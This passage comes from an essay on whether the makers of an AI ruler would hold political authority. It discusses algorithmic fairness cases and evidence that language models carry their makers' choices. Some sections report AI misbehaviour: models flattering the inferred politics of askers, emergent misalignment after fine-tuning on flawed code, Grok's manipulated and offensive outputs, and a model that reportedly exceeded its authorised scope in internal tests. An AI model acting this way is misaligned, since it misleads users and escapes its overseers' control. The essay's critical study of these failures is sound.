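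To remove any of these biases, the makers would have to decide what counts as unfair. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that the word "bias" always carries an unstated "relative to". A thermometer can be biased relative to the true temperature, but the makers can't find out what a fair share of the reservoir is by examining the reservoir. Murray-Rust and colleagues write mostly about language models, and they allow that for systems that make decisions, a law or a benchmark can supply the standard, in which case the makers have not chosen it.

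### Cost as a measure of need

Hospitals in the United States used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as a team of dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Anyone above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8.

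The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, and the hospital treated that as a measure of need. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* notes that the algorithm's cost predictions were about equally good for both races. But Black patients tended to receive less treatment for the same illnesses, so they cost less and looked healthier than they were.

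In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and illness, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

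The original algorithm was neutral in two of the four senses. There is no sign that anyone wanted to deny care to Black patients, and patients with the same expected costs got the same score whoever they were. It was not neutral in the other two senses, because its effects were unequal and a sick patient could hardly accept the low cost of their past care as a reason for not getting a nurse.

Deleting race from the data would not have helped, because the costs already reflected the difference in treatment. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus make the general point in an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Of the four popular definitions of fairness they discuss, one requires designers to remove sensitive data such as race, but much of the remaining data is biased too. Another, individual fairness, requires similar predictions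 for similar people, but somebody first has to define "similar". The swap test also depends on a choice by the designer, who decides whether cost or illness is the circumstance that counts.

Predicting cost was a reasonable decision, because sicker people generally cost more, and Obermeyer and colleagues themselves said that this kind of bias can arise from reasonable choices. Their alternative also involves choices. A simple count of chronic illnesses gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. The programmes were meant for the people who would benefit most, and the hospitals assumed that these were the sickest. But a patient with one badly managed illness might gain more from a nurse than a patient with five that are under control.

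This case is better evidence than the Long Island bridges that designs settle disputes, because one can see what a different design would have done with the same patients and the same hospital. That comparison is still a simulation. Doctors also had a say over patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, and they may have corrected some of the algorithm's mistakes.

### What an aim leaves open

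In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) argues that developers usually still have decisions to make after they have given a system the right aim. He begins with Foundem, a British price-comparison site founded by Adam and Shivaun Raff. In June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the seventies, though it stayed near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft. The Raffs campaigned for "search neutrality", the ranking of pages by relevance alone, and the European Union eventually fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

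Phillips-Brown follows the Raffs in defining an algorithm as neutral only if values external to its aim play no part in how it produces its results. By "aim" he means what a thing of that kind is for, which may differ from what its owner wants. A search engine is for finding relevant pages, even if its owner wants to make money. A photocopier designed not to copy banknotes is not neutral by this definition, because protecting the currency is external to the aim of copying.

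He then argues that no search engine can be neutral. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes Hurricane Hortense, which few people remember. A shorter, less informative page covers Hurricane Katrina, which is better known. How informative a page is and how well known its subject is are both part of relevance, but the idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each should count, so something else must determine that.

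Phillips-Brown accepts that the searcher's purpose fixes the weights for some searches. A historian of Katrina and a student of meteorology want different pages, and a good search engine would give each of them what they want. But a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose that would fix the weights.

Another reply is to choose at random. Phillips-Brown answers with the example of a newspaper that can interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If the editor draws a name from a hat, each candidate has an equal chance, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If the editor first tosses a coin to pick the party, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has twice the chance of each Republican. The editor therefore has to decide whether to be neutral between candidates or between parties before choosing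 a lottery.

Phillips-Brown's argument depends on the view that things with several dimensions are sometimes incomparable, which some philosophers reject. If there were one true weighting of informativeness against fame, a search engine could use it and be neutral. His conclusion also goes slightly beyond what his argument supports, since a programmer might set the weights out of habit, without any external value in mind. But the second premise of the argument about an AI ruler requires only the weaker claim that the aim does not set the weights, so somebody or something else must.

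The more aims a system has, the more its designer has to decide. A court's algorithm may have to give each defendant a single score that covers both the risk of committing another crime and the risk of missing trial. If one defendant is slightly more likely to commit another crime and another is slightly more likely to miss trial, neither aim determines who should score higher. A foster-care algorithm that sorts children into low, medium and high risk also needs cut-offs, and the term "high risk" does not determine whether that category starts at 10 or 50 per cent. An AI ruler would have to balance more aims still, covering water, schools, policing and everything else a government does.

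The makers don't get to decide everything, however. Phillips-Brown distinguishes values that override an aim from values that supplement it. Google overrode relevance if it put its own products above more relevant pages, and it could have avoided doing so. Values supplement an aim only when the aim leaves the answer open, and relevance sometimes settles the answer. A page about the basketball player LeBron James is more relevant to a search for his name than a philosopher's home page, whatever weights one uses.

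A maker can be neutral in a narrower, local sense if party politics played no part in setting the weights, but Phillips-Brown thinks this still leaves room for complaint. If a search engine gives a lot of weight to fame, it will rank pages about a small new party lower, even if nobody at the company has heard of the party. The party can fairly say that the company could just as well have given fame less weight, unless its pages would be less relevant under every weighting.

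### Which equality to give up

Sometimes a designer has to break one kind of equal treatment to keep another. The program COMPAS scores American defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of each group's high-risk defendants went on to reoffend.

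Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about the numbers. She proved that four quantities must satisfy this equation in any group:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
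- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program rates high risk.

The equation comes from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people will reoffend. With an FNR of 0.4, the program misses 40 per cent of them and rates the other 300 high risk. With a PPV of 0.6, these 300 make up 60 per cent of everyone rated high risk, so 500 people get that rating and 200 of them will not reoffend. Those 200 are false alarms among the 500 people who will not reoffend, which gives an FPR of 0.40.

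Another group of 1,000 has the same PPV and FNR but a base rate of 0.2. The program catches 120 of the 200 reoffenders and raises 80 false alarms. Because 800 people in this group do not reoffend, the FPR is only 0.10. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in both, but someone who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second.

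A designer could lower the first group's FPR to 0.10, but only by changing another of that group's figures. The table shows the first group's figures under three designs. In all three, the second group's PPV stays at 0.6, its FNR at 0.4 and its FPR at 0.10.

| What is equal across the groups | PPV in first group | FNR in first group | FPR in first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PPV and FNR** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
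| **PPV and FPR** | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| **FNR and FPR** | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With equal positive predictive values and false positive rates across the two groups, the program misses 85 per cent of the first group's reoffenders. With equal false negative and false positive rates, a high-risk rating means an 86 per cent chance of reoffending in one group and 60 per cent in the other, so a judge would be wrong to treat the two ratings alike. To equalize both error rates, the designer would also need a better predictor for the first group.

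This conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program never makes a mistake. Neither was true in Broward County, where Chouldechova found recorded reoffending rates of 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Those rates may partly reflect how closely the police watched each group. If so, a designer has to decide whether to correct them and by how much.

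Which equality to give up depends on what the score is for, and cannot be derived from Chouldechova's equation. If a high score sends people to jail, false alarms do the most harm, but if it brings them help with work and housing, missed cases may matter more. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Any such figure depends on someone's judgment of how bad it is to jail a person who would have done nothing wrong, so court records alone could not establish it.

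A legislature could make this judgment instead of the program's designer by writing the preferred equality into law. But a statute that only requires the court to treat both groups fairly would leave the choice to whoever writes the program.

### Three policies for an AI ruler

An AI ruler that predicted everything perfectly would avoid Chouldechova's conflict, since it would have no errors to distribute, but it would still have to choose between policies. Suppose the valley has three equally large groups of residents and three possible policies, and the ruler knows exactly how well off each group would be under each policy.

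| | Welfare of the three groups | Sum | Worst-off group | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 1 | 7.32 |
| **Policy B** | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 7.35 |
| **Policy C** | 9, 8, 3 | 20 | 3 | 7.56 |

A ruler that maximises total welfare chooses A. One that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible chooses B, and one that maximises the sum of the square roots of the groups' welfare chooses C. Taking square roots gives more weight to gains by people who have little, so a rise from 1 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 9.

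All three rules pass the swap test. If the first and third groups changed places under policy A, the three groups' welfare would be 1, 10 and 10, and each rule would give the policy the same score as before. None of the rules favours a particular group, but the third group's welfare is 1, 6 or 3 depending on which rule the makers pick.

Impartiality excludes some rules, such as one that counts the first group's welfare double. If the makers also require that more welfare count as better than less, a policy that gives every group 5 loses to B under all three rules. But many impartial rules remain. The makers could raise each welfare figure to some power between 0 and 1 before adding them up. A power of 1 gives the plain sum and a power of one half gives the square roots. The ruler switches from C to A at a power of about 0.74, so the third group would get 3 if an engineer typed 0.73 and 1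 if she typed 0.75. Another impartial rule multiplies the three figures together. A then scores 100 and the other two policies tie at 216, so someone would also have to supply a tie-breaker.

Two thought experiments suggest that greater impartiality would not settle this. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what a person would choose for a society if she did not know her place in it. Harsanyi gave her an equal chance of every place and concluded that she would want the highest average, which here means A. Rawls gave her no odds and concluded that she would protect whoever had least, which here points to B, though he meant his principle for a society's basic institutions rather than for single policies. Both hid the chooser's place from her, but they reached different conclusions because they disagreed about how someone should act under uncertainty.

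Before the table existed, the makers would also have defined welfare, listed the policies, and divided the residents into groups. The choice of groups can matter a great deal. Under B each group averages 6, but if half of one group had 11 and the other half had 1, a finer division would show the worst-off residents doing no better than under A. The makers would also have decided whether to count people who live downstream of the valley or who have not been born yet.

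### If ethics has a right answer

Someone who believes in moral truth could object that only one of these rules is correct. The makers would then have no more choice about which rule is correct than an engineer has about the strength of steel. In this view, the disagreement between A, B and C only shows that two of the three rules are mistaken.

This may be so, but the premise is that impartiality alone doesn't settle such disputes. If the square-root rule is true, it is true for some reason besides impartiality, such as the greater moral importance of helping people who have little. The makers would have to find that reason and be confident enough in it to impose the rule on people who disagree.

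An engineer's figure for the strength of steel is not an exercise of power over anyone, because other engineers can test it and will get the same result. The reply seems to need a similar proof from moral philosophers, which would make the makers' choice of rule a formality. Philosophers have argued about these rules for decades without producing one. Until they do, residents would have to take the makers' word for which rule is true, though some would have heard from their priest that a different rule is true. Whether makers who happened to be right would still hold authority over the residents is a separate question.

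If the makers are unsure which rule is true, they could hedge. Suppose they think the three rules are equally likely to be true. They might add up each policy's scores from all three rules, and then B wins with about 31.3. But the rules use different scales, so the makers might first rescale each one to give its best policy 1 and its worst policy 0. Then C wins, with about 2.1 against 1.1 for B. Or they could give each rule one vote, and the policies would tie with one vote each. All three procedures are impartial between the residents and between the rules.

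Even if ethics has a right answer, designers have to decide what counts as sufficient evidence for it and how to act while they lack it.

### If the AI works it out

Perhaps the makers could tell the AI to find the right rule without knowing it themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be, so that programmers would not write their own values into it. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky presented this as a way of asking people what they want, not a final answer, and he expected that their extrapolated wishes might replace the procedure itself.

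This would take many decisions away from the makers. They would not have to pick the square-root rule, and the AI's conclusions might surprise or appall them. An honest version of the proposal would resemble a dictatorship of programmers much less than a ruler with the acreage rule built in would.

The makers would still have to write the procedure. They would decide whose wishes to extrapolate, and it is not obvious whether to include small children or people who have just died. They would also decide what it means for someone to be more like the person they wish to be, which is difficult when someone wishes to be both more obedient to God and more independent. The order in which people learn things might change what they end up wanting, so the makers might have to choose that order too.

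The makers would also have to decide how much agreement is enough. Suppose that after extrapolation 60 per cent of the valley's residents favour C, 25 per cent favour B and 15 per cent favour A. If the makers require a majority, the ruler adopts C. If they require three quarters, it does nothing and the existing policy continues. If that policy is A, it stays in force even though only 15 per cent favour it. Fisher and colleagues' warning that inaction favours the stronger side applies here.

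A defender might say that an AI has a better claim than any human to make these choices. Murray-Rust and colleagues report an argument by Neuman that language models contain representations of many social identities without living as any one of them, which would give them a moral standpoint that no individual person could have. They reply that a model still has a particular standpoint. Its makers selected and filtered the text it learned from, then tuned how it answers. Neuman may be right that a model represents more points of view than a person does, but knowing what farmers and townspeople think does not tell a ruler how much weight to give each. How strongly real models reflect their makers' views is an empirical question.

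If the AI designed the extrapolation procedure, the same difficulty would arise again, because the AI would need some instructions for judging designs. Still, the makers could test how much their instructions matter by running many versions with different orders of learning and different thresholds and comparing the results. If nearly all of them led to C, the residents would have good reason to think that C did not depend on the makers' preferences, though the test would cover only the versions the makers had thought to try.

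### If little is left to decide

The last reply is that these cases are unusually hard and most government is easier. If the valley's dam is cracking, the ruler should repair it under every rule in the table. Phillips-Brown's distinction supports this reply, since the makers' values need to come in only where the aim doesn't determine what to do. Raz's point about degrees supports it too. Impartiality might settle 95 decisions in 100, and a ruler whose makers had influenced only the other five would be far more neutral than most human governments.

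It is a good reply, but the number of open decisions is a poor measure of their importance. The single choice between A and B makes a sixfold difference to the third group. The dispute between heads and acres is also only one question, but the answer determines who can afford to keep living in the valley.

Small choices can also add up. Suppose two applicants for a permit are often equally deserving, and the ruler breaks every tie in favour of the one who applied first. This hardly matters in any single case. But if people with office jobs can apply at nine in the morning and shift workers cannot, shift workers will lose nearly every tie for years. A separate lottery for each tie would prevent this, but the makers would first have to decide whether to draw among people, households or districts.

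Fisher and colleagues suggest ways for chatbots to get closer to neutrality, such as declining to answer a political question or setting out all the reasonable views. They admit that people disagree about which views are reasonable. A ruler could explain its decisions this way, but it could not replace them with a balanced summary, because it still has to decide how far to open the reservoir gate this afternoon.

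A ruler could test each decision under several impartial rules, act on its own only when the rules agree, and otherwise let the residents vote on the remaining options. This would probably be the fairest of these designs, and it would leave the makers much less to decide, but they would still have to choose the rules. If they chose only the sum and the sum of square roots, the residents could vote for policy A or C but not B.

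## How far AI models carry their makers' choices

The dry valley example assumes that the water ruler does what its makers decided. Real makers may have much less control, and the third premise, that the makers' choices settle disputes, depends on how much they have. Nobody has built an AI ruler, so the nearest evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from an enormous number of examples to continue a passage of text, and further training turns that ability into useful answers. Researchers have asked them many political questions, and some makers have openly tried to change the answers.

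### Where makers can intervene

Makers begin by choosing the text a model learns from. They then train it on sample conversations and have people, or other models, compare pairs of answers so that the preferred kind becomes more likely. Many companies also write a specification, a document describing how the model should behave, and use it to judge answers during training. Whoever runs a chatbot can also add standing instructions, called a system prompt, to the start of every conversation.

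At each of these points, Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish between who the makers are, what they intend and what the model does. For example, the makers of C4, a collection of web text, wanted to filter out harmful content, but their filter also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

Some of these interventions are much easier than others. A company has to retrain the model to change the training text, whereas one employee can rewrite a system prompt overnight. The number of people involved also varies. Millions of people wrote the training text without knowing that a model would learn from it. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention Kenyan workers who rated answers for a dollar an hour. Their ratings shaped the model, but they had no say in its purpose.

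### Nineteen models on 3,991 people

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal in January 2026, makes the boldest claim for the makers' influence in its title. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets. They avoided asking directly for political opinions because the answers change with the wording of the question. Everyone on the list was born after 1850 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages. Each model answered in whichever of those languages it supported.

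The researchers then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They averaged the scores over people with similar politics, using 61 tags for causes such as environmentalism and nationalisation.

Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people tagged with equality, peace and minority groups, while models from Arab countries were relatively critical of them. American models answering in English were warmer towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were warmer towards Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, favoured people associated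 with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, quotes one of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, as saying that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter given how widely people use these models.

A model's answers can match the views of its maker's country even if the maker never chose that outcome. The same model gave different assessments in different languages, which probably no company planned. Some of the difference between regions could also come from language, if models from Arab countries supplied a larger share of the Arabic answers. And because each model graded its own descriptions, a model that tended to rate bland sentences as positive would have appeared to favor more people.

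Buyl and colleagues argue that differences between regions point to design choices as well as language. But a company can make a design choice without choosing an ideology, for example by adding Arabic text so that its model writes good Arabic. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to identify causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

The paper's title also overstates the results for American models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came out close to xAI's, and Meta's close to Google's, but most people would not group those companies that way by politics. Teuken fits the title best. Its German makers explicitly set out to reflect European values, and in French and Spanish it stood out at the progressive end of the scale.

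### A lean already in the text

Researchers can look for causes when the training data are public. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the six datasets behind three open models and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 per cent of the documents in the initial training text were classified as left- or right-leaning, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was lowest, at 1.66 to 1, in the more carefully filtered text used towards the end of initial training for a model called OLMo 3, and highest, at about 6.3 to 1, in the sample conversations then used to train the same model to answer.

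Across eight issues, including migration and welfare, the average correlation between the data and the models' positions was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. OLMo 3 already leaned the same way before its makers trained it on any conversations. Later training strengthened some of its positions but did not reverse them.

This correlation can't show that each model took its views from its own makers' selection of data, because the initial datasets are too similar. Their positions correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.92 with one dataset, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with a second, the model must correlate at 0.77 or more with the second, even if it never learned from the second dataset. The result fits just as well with a leaning common to most English text online. Ceron and colleagues also caution that they found an association and have not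 shown that changing the data would change the model.

If a company collects web text much as its competitors do and gets a left-leaning model, it chose to use web text but didn't choose the leaning. But makers select the sample conversations much more deliberately, and those were the most lopsided data.

### The same question from a Republican

Most recent tests place language models left of centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that seven of eight models leaned liberal, while Grok leaned slightly right, but not by a statistically significant margin. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with those of real parties and found the models left-leaning or centrist.

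However, the result depends on the task. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning news articles. Most over-represented the right, and centrist views made up only 4 to 22 per cent of the summaries rather than a third. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects that tests with a fixed set of answers do not reflect how people normally use chatbots. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models one well-known political quiz in 300 set-ups. The models mostly came out on the libertarian left, but the language, the instructions and the answer format all significantly affected the score.

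The asker's politics can matter even more. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 divisive survey questions. When the questions gave no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of them. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the question began with "As a conservative Republican", and rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat.

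Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models also flatter askers who are not identified. When asked to describe such a person, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked what the person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel admit that a model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of what produces it. A model could also have a real left-wing lean and still flatter conservatives, to which they reply that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right for a Republican. But there were only six models, and how far each one moved is calculated from its starting point, so some such pattern could arise by chance.

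These models fail the swap test because their answers change depending on who asks the question, which a left-right score does not show. Probably no one ordered this. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and training on their preferences plausibly taught the models to agree with the user.

### Grok and its owner

Musk complains in public about Grok's answers, so outsiders can watch him trying to change them. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a user asking Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation and getting the answer "misinformation and disinformation." Musk said he would "fix that by morning," and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

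The New York Times tested whether such fixes had a wider effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). The newspaper found that by 11 July 2025 xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke," a word people use mainly about social issues, so on those issues he often got the opposite of what he wanted.

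The system prompt is also where one person can change a model's behavior the most with the least effort. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt on the social network X, and the chatbot began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated the company's policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the person had bypassed xAI's review process, and Neowin reports that the company did not disclose who it was. If xAI's account is right, the instruction came from someone with access to the prompt and not from the company's leadership, so "the makers' choice" can mean one employee's choice against the wishes of the rest.

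Two months later, Grok drew on its owner's opinions without being instructed to, as far as outsiders could see. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel." Another user saw it search for Grok's own earlier statements and answer "Palestine." Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt. He guessed that the model had connected two facts, that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and he thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended the searches.

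xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later and added a line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Outsiders can't check whether the behaviour was really an accident. If it was, a maker's views can reach a model's answers simply because the model can find out who owns it.

### Questions a model must refuse

In China the state acts as one of the makers. Its 2023 rules on public AI services require them to uphold "core socialist values," and a February 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, sets a test for this. A company must assemble at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The company must also assemble 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those, so a company can't pass with a model that avoids politics altogether.

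When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users soon found that its app would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Some saw an answer appear and then vanish, which suggests a filter separate from the model. But DeepSeek had published the model for download, and the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer such questions and released it the following month.

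A model may refuse to argue for many political positions without being under state control. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write essays as political extremists and measured how much of the political map each would cover. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 covered 1.3 per cent and one of Alibaba's covered more than half, while Claude 2.1, from the American company Anthropic, covered only 0.3 per cent. The essays also addressed general propositions from a political quiz rather than subjects the Chinese government censors. The Chinese rules and the refusals about Tiananmen are much better evidence of the government's influence.

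### Official definitions of neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Neutrality here depends on what developers intend, so a company could comply even if its model had unintentionally picked up a political leaning from the web.

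The only example of an ideology that the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, and that choice is itself hardly neutral. But the order's complaint had some basis. In February 2024 Google's image generator produced racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. Google paused the feature and explained that it had tuned the generator to show a range of people without allowing for cases where it clearly should not.

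Two leading developers published their own tests that autumn. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and some angrily slanted to the left or right. A model grades each answer for five faults, such as volunteering a political opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors.

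The test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is closer to the swap test. It pairs requests for the same work from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and measures whether the model helps both sides equally well. Across 1,350 pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, two of Anthropic's own models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

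Both companies decided what counted as a fault and used their own models as graders, although Anthropic also checked its results with other companies' models. A good score is also weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems. Grok 4 came close to the top of Anthropic's table a few months after users had caught it looking up its owner's opinions. A model can also write equally good essays for both sides and still favour the Democrats in a survey where it has to choose. De Bie went further, telling Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved," because a model always has to choose what to emphasise.

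### Results nobody asked for

Makers can only carry out a choice if they know what their training will do, and often they don't. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws, none of which had anything to do with politics or ethics. The model then gave alarming answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, for instance recommending that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a class on security, the effect disappeared. They could prevent the problem once they had found it, but a company that had not looked for it could easily have released the model.

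Simpler attempts at control fail too. Chatterjee told models to answer as an authoritarian left-winger, but most did not become more authoritarian. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that models often fail to follow their makers' written specifications. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages after an update. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes the instructions that xAI blamed, which were to reply like a human, match the tone of the post and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct." xAI said it had wanted an engaging chatbot, but these instructions had led Grok to ignore its core values.

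The most serious recent case concerns a model's actions rather than its opinions. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped plans for a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fix this before the release date and did not, though it could still keep the model from the public. This failure is better evidence about a future ruler than any survey of opinions, because a ruler that oversteps its authority is dangerous whatever its politics.

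### What the makers chose

The cases fall roughly into three groups.

| | Cases | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Chinese refusals; Teuken's European outlook; the Grok prompt of May 2025, for whoever wrote it | The makers, or a government that commands them |
| **Unintended but correctable** | Google's soldiers; Grok 4's searches for Musk's views; the effect of the flawed code | The makers, once somebody notices |
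| **Beyond the makers' control so far** | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authorised scope; possibly Grok's move to the left on social issues | Nobody yet, though the makers can withhold the model |

A case can move from one group to another. The left-wing lean of most models may have begun as an unintended result of training on web text, but researchers have been publishing evidence of it since 2023. If a company knows about the lean and could reduce it but doesn't, the lean belongs in the first group, as do the steps an architect keeps designing after the campaign for ramps. If the company has tried to reduce the lean and failed, it belongs in the third group. The company may be the only one that knows which is true.

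The third premise therefore holds for the first group, and for the second once the makers know of the problem and could fix it. It fails for the third group. If makers released a ruler they knew they could not control, they would have chosen to let it rule, but they would not have chosen how it settled the valley's dispute about water.

### From a chatbot to a ruler

Chatbots' opinions are not a reliable basis for predicting an AI ruler's decisions. The same model can lean left in a survey and right in a news summary, so neither result shows how it would divide the water in a reservoir. An AI ruler's makers would also train it for different work and, ideally, test it more carefully. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may reflect their makers' intentions more faithfully or less so.

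Flattery would also have different consequences if an AI ruled. A chatbot can satisfy both a farmer and a townswoman by telling them what they want to hear, but a ruler with one reservoir to divide between them can't. If it still tried to please people, it might favour whoever had petitioned it last, or whoever it inferred was powerful.

People can also choose between chatbots. Buyl and colleagues think a variety of models with different outlooks may be healthy for democracy, and De Bie compares this variety to a free press, which liberal democracies protect without requiring each newspaper to be neutral. People in the valley can't choose between rulers in this way, because they all have to live under the same one.

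Competition and curious customers also help to expose faults. xAI changed Grok 4's instructions within days because users had noticed it searching for Musk's posts, repeated the question themselves and published the results. The valley's residents could not rerun last summer's drought to see whether the ruler would divide the water differently. Unless its makers showed them how it reached its decisions, they might never know whose opinions it had looked up.

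## When shaping a ruler amounts to ruling

Aristotle taught Alexander the Great but did not rule the Persian Empire. The makers of the dry valley's AI ruler could likewise choose its water rule, and have it carry out their choice exactly, without ruling anyone. This conflicts with the fourth premise of the argument, which is that people who settle such matters for everyone else, without having to answer to them, have authority over them.

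Makers can stand in at least four relations to the residents, and these are easy to confuse. A hydrologist has causal influence if the ruler's engineers read her textbook as students. Her book may have changed how much water every household in the valley gets. But she may never have heard of the valley, and she could not have used the book to give the town more water or the farms less.

The keeper of the reservoir gate has power over the farmers downstream, because she can open the gate or leave it shut and knows how either choice would affect them. *Power and Equality* defines political power as the opportunity to influence political decisions, which are usually laws and other directives that a group regularly enforces or widely considers binding. Every voter has a little of this power, and the makers of an AI ruler would have a great deal of it, at least until they finished their work.

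An inspector who never operates a sluice gate still has authority if the farmers and their neighbours believe they must close their own sluices when she tells them to. The makers' position is odd in this respect, because the residents would habitually obey the ruler and might not know its makers' names. But the legislators who voted for the speed limit had authority over drivers, most of whom could not name any of them.

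Domination and authority can each exist without the other. A thief who has copied the key to the reservoir gate dominates the farmers, because he can use it whenever he likes and answers to nobody. The inspector has authority but might not dominate anyone, if the farmers can appeal her orders to a court that sometimes overturns them.

### Why a maker might count as a ruler

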